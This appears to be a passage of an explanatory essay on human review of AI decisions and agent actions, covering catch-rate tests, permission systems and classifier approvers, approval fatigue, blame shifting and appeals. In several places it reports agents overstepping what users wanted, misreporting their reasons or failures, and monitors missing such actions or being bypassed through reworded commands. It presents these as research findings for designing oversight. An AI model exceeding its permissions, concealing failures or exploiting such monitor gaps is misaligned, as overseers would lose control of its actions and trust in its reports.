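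The agency could take 100 claims for which experienced officials had established the right answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and spread them over a month's queues. It would have to stop the resulting letters from going out. If caseworkers corrected 60 of the claims, the team's true catch rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. Ten planted claims are too few to judge one caseworker, because someone who corrected six of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

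The planted errors must resemble real ones. A claim with somebody else's name on it is easy to spot, so a good score on such claims is little evidence that caseworkers would catch a mistake in back wages. Planted errors should also be rare, because caseworkers who expect one in every few files will read more carefully than usual.

This test doesn't measure the false override rate. To measure it, experienced officials need to reread a random sample of the decisions that caseworkers changed. At the rates used so far, caseworkers change 980 recommendations a month, 380 of which were correct, so a sample of 200 would contain about 78 false overrides.

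The approval rate is much easier to collect but can't replace either test, because the same rate can occur with very different numbers of wrong decisions. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Suppose the agency's caseworkers also accept 95 per cent of recommendations and change the other 1,000 each month. If those are the 1,000 that the model got wrong, no wrong decisions remain. If caseworkers choose them at random, they correct 50 errors and create 950, leaving 1,900 wrong decisions.

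Approvals can also hide corrections. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who corrects every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100 per cent, but the system would keep making mistakes if it worked alone. Jarmak also describes a practitioner's proposal to give AI systems more freedom once people approve about 95 per cent of their actions unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that figure.

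Time per case can reveal some failures, since a caseworker who approves files in three seconds can't have read the payroll records. But a caseworker may decide an easy claim quickly because of experience, or take longer because of an interruption. The agency would learn more by also logging whether caseworkers opened the payroll record, and comparing catch rates on planted claims when they did and didn't open it. If it instead imposed a ten-minute minimum, some caseworkers would leave files open while they did something else.

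If caseworkers catch less than the break-even share of errors in the planted claims (38 per cent at a false override rate of 2 per cent), the agency could give them more time, put the payroll record on the first screen, or have them judge each claim before seeing the recommendation, then repeat the test. If the catch rate does not improve, the agency would do better to move the review hours to claims where caseworkers can find the errors.

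## Do approval points work for AI agents?

The benefits model produces one recommendation for each claim, but an AI agent can reach dozens of approval points in a single task. Suppose the agency finds the fault with back wages and a programmer there asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent reads the program, edits it, runs the tests, finds the 500 claims the fault may have affected and corrects their records. Some of these steps could do far more damage than wrongly refusing one claim, because one bad command can alter every record in the database.

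### Blocked, allowed or sent to a person

A permission system typically sorts an agent's proposed actions into three groups. "Deny" rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, "allow" rules let low-risk actions go ahead, and a person decides on the rest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this arrangement an approval gate and classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. The agency's programmer might block the agent from sending letters, let it read files and run tests, and require approval before it changes a live claim.

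According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code checks each action against deny rules first, then "ask" rules, which bring up a prompt, and then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic notes in its guide to permission modes that deny rules apply even when the user has switched off every prompt. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow rules ahead of ask rules. An action that matches both would bring up a prompt in Claude Code but run automatically in Docker's system, so an organisation that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker's system could lose an approval point without noticing.

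The software enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, whereas a written instruction to leave live claims alone only makes the agent less likely to touch them. But the rules for typed commands match a command's wording, not its effect, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule may not block a program if the agent calls it in another form. For firmer limits, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach.

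Huang and Zhou propose several such limits on an agent, including a spending cap, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, the agent might copy 500 claims into a folder for testing and later publish that folder with the repaired code. A programmer could approve both steps without realising that the second would expose the claimants' data.

People can also remove approval points as they work. Many Claude Code prompts include an option not to ask again. For file edits, that choice lasts until the session ends, but for shell commands it usually applies to later sessions on the same project too. A programmer who chooses it to save time one afternoon may therefore remove that approval point permanently.

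### Why an agent is harder to supervise than a score

A caseworker checking an AI's decision to "refuse" can compare one output with one file. A programmer overseeing an agent may be asked to approve running a script called "fix claims", and whether that is safe depends on what the agent wrote in the script thirty steps earlier. The request looks the same whether the script corrects 500 records or overwrites 20,000.

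According to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has already done, what it is doing now and what might follow. The approver is usually also the user, who is trying to finish their work. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. Its account of them is not always reliable, since its stated reasons may differ from what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures. If several agents share the work, one may fail to pass on something another needs.

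Reviewing every step properly removes much of the benefit of using an agent. If the repair involves 120 actions and the programmer spends a minute on each, approval takes two hours, and the agent can do nothing while it waits. People therefore look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on two unsafe assumptions, that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

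Usage data suggest that people supervise AI agents less as tasks become more complex. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify about a million actions by its business customers' agents. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, they may also omit reviews that customers' staff carried out later, outside the records that Anthropic can see.

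### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were taking part in a coding study and being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed.

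The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
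| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is less than one percentage point better than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though even fresh testers did far worse than the fresh reviewer in Turan's simulation, who catches everything. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue.

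The study has important limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. They also knew less about the code than its owner would. A programmer at the benefits agency might recognise the name of the live database at once. But the same programmer might have clicked through thousands of harmless prompts over the past year, while the testers had only one session. The 13.6 per cent figure is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in this kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure how many the agency's programmer would miss.

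Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without waiting for human approval. It published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. The comparison of catch rates also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 even though it would be useless in practice.

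Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by agents used by its employees, or about 40. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. These mistakes are harder to recognise than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the 89 per cent in the later study may be too favourable.

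### What people do in their own projects

In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object when they have a whole proposal to consider and expect their answer to affect the work. These rejections don't show that they are good at catching dangerous plans, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

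Many users have also removed prompts altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some typed commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without a classifier, these users would often have no check at all.

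Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

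Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that an organisation's customers or staff rely on. This is a little hard to reconcile with a study in which people missed six dangerous commands out of seven. The advice makes sense if people review a few important changes to a familiar system much more carefully than a tester facing a stream of prompts. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

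People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

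This is encouraging, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Some people interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. Even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns proceed uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People who dislike supervising agents may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

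Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can bring a person in at a useful moment, but only when the model recognizes that something is unclear. If it confidently misreads the agency's rule on back wages, it has no reason to ask.

### Fewer approvals, or better conditions for the approver

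One response to approval fatigue is to automate routine approvals and have people review only consequential actions. Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but its data provide some support for it. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions it classified appeared irreversible. If eight of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, a programmer could spend ten minutes reviewing each of the eight in less time than it would take to spend five seconds on every action.

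Those eight actions are hard to find because a change that looks reversible can do lasting harm, just as a wrong refusal can. The programmer also has to judge each one without having followed the other 992.

Mitchell and colleagues start from this second problem. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI can weaken the attention, judgement and skills that supervision requires. On this view, handing over routine work leaves people least prepared for the rare cases when they must take control. They want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

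Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the approval itself and the reviewer's job. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, offer alternatives, or ask the reviewer at a critical moment what assumption the approval rests on. Employers could share long tasks between people, enforce breaks, and give the approval to someone who doesn't benefit from a "yes". They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data for other purposes.

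Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training could favour such summaries over ones that prompt users to look more closely. They present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because a tired person won't read them closely and no screen design can make up for a shift that is too long.

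The evidence for the problem they describe is stronger than the evidence for their solutions. Nobody has tested all the proposals together on people supervising agents, and some of the evidence that AI use erodes skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays, or from people's own reports. Users may also dislike being slowed down. If approval takes too much work, more of them may switch it off, as many Claude Code users already have.

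The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks and limits within which an agent may act without asking. The positions differ on whether people will still be capable of making the consequential decisions once the routine ones are gone. The tester study supports removing people from routine prompts, where they added almost nothing to the classifier, but it provides little evidence about how well they would handle the remaining decisions. The benefits agency could combine the two approaches by letting a classifier handle the 120 small steps, then having the programmer and an experienced caseworker review the proposed changes to all 500 claims as one batch, with the old and new income side by side.

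### What Singapore's guidance recommends

Official guidance is moving away from approval of every action. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, sets out when an organisation should require a person's approval in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends approval before:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
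- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions above a limit the user has set, such as a purchase over a certain price.

Correcting the cleaner's claim would meet the first test, and sending her a letter would meet the second.

Under the framework, an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. A yes or no is enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing a plan may do better to edit it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require written reasons before the person approves or rejects. If the approver is unreachable, or no policy covers a new kind of action, the system should refuse by default.

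IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. Reading files needs no approval. Permission to edit files expires when the session ends, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has allowed similar commands before. Requiring fresh approval makes "don't ask again" less dangerous, if the software detects that the command is suspicious.

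IMDA advises organisations to audit their approvers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. As with the benefits caseworkers, planting errors to see whether approvers catch them would be a better test.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Its companion report on agents assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends structured human decisions at defined points, which deployers should match to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. The report also warns that outsiders may try to exploit a reviewer's fatigue or trust.

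Several products already have graded controls of this kind. Bengio and colleagues describe those in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. An Amazon service lets a person confirm a proposed action or take control of it to change the details.

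The Consensus also recommends "graduated autonomy", which means relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. However, approval records can overstate an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands in a month and its reviewers stop 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The log would show only one or two rejections, and the agent would seem far safer than it was. An organisation should therefore base decisions to relax approval on independent tests or careful audits, not on how often people clicked "approve".

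### When an AI approves an AI

Auto mode replaces the person at most approval points with another AI model, a classifier. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can inspect and reverse later. The classifier checks all other actions in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flagged.

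The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 real cases of overreach. Adding the second check reduced wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic chose a system that interrupts users much less but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. An organisation that handles benefit payments might reasonably have chosen differently.

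An AI approver doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent. When Anthropic described the system, both the classifier and the agent ran on Claude models. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but both the agent and the classifier treated the request as permission.

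Anthropic tries to limit this by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. In tests, including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. But without this information, if the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

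People and classifiers can also miss the same things. In the tester study, people stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. To be useful, a second check should use different information. For example, before a script runs, a program could count how many claims it would change.

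Outside testing can expose some shared weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial harmful actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo kept some of the tests secret from Anthropic, so the classifier didn't improve just by learning the answers. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the 7 per cent doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

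When an AI approves actions, whoever writes its rules makes much of the decision. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions on how to interpret an action and what counts as consent, and supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block. Customers can change what the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. The benefits agency could, for example, add a rule against changing live claims. If it keeps the defaults, a software company has in effect decided which actions by the agency's agent are acceptable. A mistake in the fixed instructions would affect every customer at once.

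People still choose the task, set the limits and decide whether to use an AI approver at all. They also decide some of the difficult cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. But this safeguard responds only to blocked actions, so no prompt appears if the classifier wrongly allows a script to overwrite 20,000 claims.

Even a much better approver than the testers would miss some of these mistakes. If the agency's agents proposed 500 dangerous commands a year, then at the rates in the study, human approvers would let through about 430 and the classifier about 55. The agency would need backups to reverse the damage and regular audits of what the classifier had allowed, including actions nobody had thought to question.

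## Who answers for an approved output, and can it be appealed?

If a programmer approves a script that overwrites 20,000 claims, the log names the programmer as the approver, even if nobody could have spotted the fault from the prompt. Every approval step has the side effect of identifying a person who said yes, and an inquiry into what went wrong will probably start with that person.

### The nearest person

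*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the two researchers behind the term "liability sponge", examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation. John Naughton's column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. The Uber driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors did not criminally charge the company, which had designed the job.

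That driver was watching a television show, so the blame was partly deserved. Ben Green describes another case of shared responsibility in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but Green argues that the people who chose to give detectives such a tool were more responsible for the arrest.

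Organizations can also shift blame before anything goes wrong. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks. A deployer can then pass some of the blame to a caseworker by putting the caseworker's name on every decision. In the benefits agency, the developer may know that the model misreads payroll records, and managers give caseworkers four minutes for each file. The caseworker who signs the cleaner's refusal controls neither the model nor the time limit.

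### Somebody has to answer

The natural reply is that somebody must be answerable. If the caseworker can blame the model, the agency can blame the developer, and the developer can cite its contract, then the cleaner has nobody to hold to account. Being answerable may also change how people work, since a caseworker who expects to explain the refusal at a hearing has a reason to open the payroll record.

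This reply assumes that the responsible person could have found the mistake. Lawyers are a good test because they nearly always could. A lawyer who signs a court filing can change every word, has the training to understand the filing, and can look up a cited case in a few minutes. Many lawyers have nevertheless filed briefs citing cases that an AI model made up (known as hallucinations), and judges hold them personally responsible. Specialist tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

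The penalties vary widely. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports two from March 2026: $109,700 in sanctions and costs in an Oregon case, which observers believed to be the largest total for one lawyer's misuse of AI, and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. Its total for all of February was $250. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Orders like that one punish the offending lawyers and also pay the other side for checking.

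Some judges consider what each lawyer could realistically have done. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in another Delaware court, where opponents told a lawyer that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. It did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

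The lawyer in that case was not a moral crumple zone, because rereading the cases would have solved the problem. But if a policy and a training course were always enough to protect employers, they would have little reason to ask whether their staff had time to follow the policy.

### Have the sanctions worked?

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in it that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. But the number of cases worldwide has been falling during 2026. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. The database then held 2,334 cases in total.

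Either the fines or better AI tools could explain the decline. The largest fine came in March and the numbers fell afterwards, but Charlotin mostly credits the tools. Nobody can tell from the counts which explanation is right, because there is no comparison group of lawyers who got the better tools without the threat of sanctions.

The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because cases take time to reach the database. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to another Vaquill page (2026), which means it grew by 150 in about six weeks, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter. Some of the added cases were therefore probably older, and the totals for earlier quarters may still rise. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), published on 3 September, and 100 eight weeks later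 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. An invented case is easy to expose because nobody can find it, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that an account of it is false.

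The database counts only what judges noticed and wrote about. In *A Typology of Typos*, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park looked for the rest in millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6 per cent of citations were defective every year, even before generative AI, because people also make citation mistakes.

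Scientists, by contrast, are rarely fined for a false reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, which found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist. There were at least 147,000 in 2025, and journals caught only a fraction of them. The contrast with law could mean that personal responsibility keeps lawyers more careful than scientists, but the two studies measured different things, and a rise of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to see among legal citations when 6 per cent were already defective.

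Modest fines may not deter a lawyer in a hurry. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours, worth $600 in fees, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that someone notices half of these. A lawyer who never checks is then caught once in 40 briefs, so a $5,000 fine costs $125 a brief on average. Checking would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $24,000. Lawyers also risk their reputations, but that doesn't stop everyone. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

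The evidence that sanctions make lawyers check AI output is weak, even though lawyers have the means to check it. The case for punishing the benefits caseworker is weaker still. A caseworker with 20 seconds for each file can't check the payroll record however large the penalty is, and would probably respond by finding another job. It makes more sense to penalize whoever set the time limit.

### What did the official know?

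British public law addresses that question through the Tameside duty, which requires public decision-makers to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. The duty comes from a case about the council of Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council to carry out a plan to end selective schooling that its newly elected leaders had dropped. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled the order unlawful.

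Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, considers the duty on officials who act on AI advice. Unlike the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the duty still applies when a person was meaningfully involved. A court could therefore ask whether the caseworker knew which records the model had read and how often it was wrong about records with several kinds of payment, and whether anybody had tried to find out.

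A claimant brings such a case against the public body, not the individual official. If that body never measured the model's errors, it can't easily defend itself by saying the caseworker should have been more sceptical. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guidance for councils, warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key data came from or how good they are.

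Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two government tools, one that summarises asylum cases and one that searches policy documents. It finds no adequate assessment of how they affect the quality of decisions. If that is right, even a careful official can't find out how often summaries leave out something important, such as an account of torture. The official could still read the full interview, but the summary is meant to make that unnecessary.

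The duty is not very demanding in most cases. Courts generally let an authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority would have stopped where it did. They may expect more where the stakes are high. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case suggesting that ministers have a heavier duty of inquiry in certain decisions to detain migrants. A successful claimant usually wins only a fresh decision, which may be another refusal. For the cleaner, an ordinary appeal would be quicker and cheaper than a court case about what the agency knew about its software.

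### How many people appeal?

If everyone had access to a good appeal, the agency might stop approving outputs in advance and instead correct mistakes when people complained. There is unusually good data on how this works in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, and nearly all members need their insurer's permission in advance for some treatments.

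KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against only about 470,000 of the refusals (11.5 per cent), leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged, but about 380,000 of the appeals (80.7 per cent) succeeded at least in part.

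Nobody knows how many of those refusals were wrong. The share is probably well below 80 per cent, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor supplies a missing document. But if even one in nine was wrong, about 400,000 wrong refusals were left in place, more than were reversed on appeal. The figures also don't show which refusals involved AI.

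KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67 per cent figure doesn't show that the Medicare Advantage rate has fallen since 2024, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer with three appeals can report the same percentage as one with 30,000.

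Independent review may explain the difference between the programmes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider will see it next. The patients and treatments also differ between programmes, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

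### How many errors survive?

Suppose the benefits agency lets the model refuse 5,000 claims a month on its own, and 600 of the refusals are wrong. Appeal reviewers correct 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach them. If wrongly refused claimants appeal at the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5 per cent, 69 appeal and about 55 get their money. The table compares this with approval by caseworkers who catch 60 per cent of the errors.

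| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only; 11.5% of those wrongly refused appeal | 55 | 545 |
| Appeals only; 34.5% of those wrongly refused appeal | 166 | 434 |
| Approval before the letter goes out; no appeals | 360 | 240 |
| Approval, then appeals by 11.5% of those still wrongly refused | 382 | 218 |

Appeals alone would match the caseworkers only if 75 per cent of the people wrongly refused appealed. But an approval step that caught only 5 per cent of the errors would correct 30, fewer than appeals would at the low rate. An agency whose caseworkers rubber-stamp refusals could therefore correct more errors by abolishing the step and spending the money on helping people to appeal.

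Appeals can take more or less reviewer time per corrected error than approving every refusal, depending on how many of the people who appeal have good cases. If 575 people appeal, or 11.5 per cent of everyone refused, and each review takes half an hour, reviewers spend about 290 hours. That is more than five hours per corrected error if 69 of those people were wrongly refused, but less than two if 207 were. Approving all 5,000 refusals at 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours, or about three and a half hours per corrected error. The cleaner has a good case, but she may not appeal, because she has just left hospital and may not know that back wages don't count.

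A claimant who appeals may have to wait up to 80 days under Colorado's deadlines. An agency can compensate for the low number of appeals by checking whether each successful one reveals an error that affected other people. If a claimant proves that the model counted back wages as income, for example, the agency can search for every other refusal with the same error and reopen it without waiting for a complaint.

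### A person for every complaint

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires a version of this arrangement. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must then give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

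Having people review decisions on appeal makes sense when a platform makes millions of them and can restore most of what it wrongly removes. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so both kinds of mistake can be challenged. When the benefits model overpays a claimant, there is no equivalent person to challenge the decision.

However, the wording leaves room for a person to supervise decisions without making them. A platform could have a model draft an answer to every complaint and a moderator approve hundreds of them an hour, and people would then dispute whether the decisions were still solely automated. Restoring an account also can't undo all the harm from its suspension. A trader whose sales account is suspended for a week loses that week's income even if the complaint succeeds.

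### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks that policymakers have consistently placed the burden on the wrong people. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

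One flaw Green finds in policies that require human oversight of algorithms is that they lack supporting evidence. A nominal approver can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often override algorithms in the wrong cases, and policies that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it.

The other flaw is that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it must not change any, there is no reason to use it. Green thinks the court should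 have asked whether the score was good enough to influence a sentence at all.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system whose purpose is unjust. If a city should not track its residents with facial recognition, an officer who catches every false match only makes the tracking more accurate.

Green proposes instead that an agency justify a system in two stages before adopting it. The first is a written report, in which the agency must show that the use is not one that should be banned outright, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the algorithm may decide largely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and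 the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

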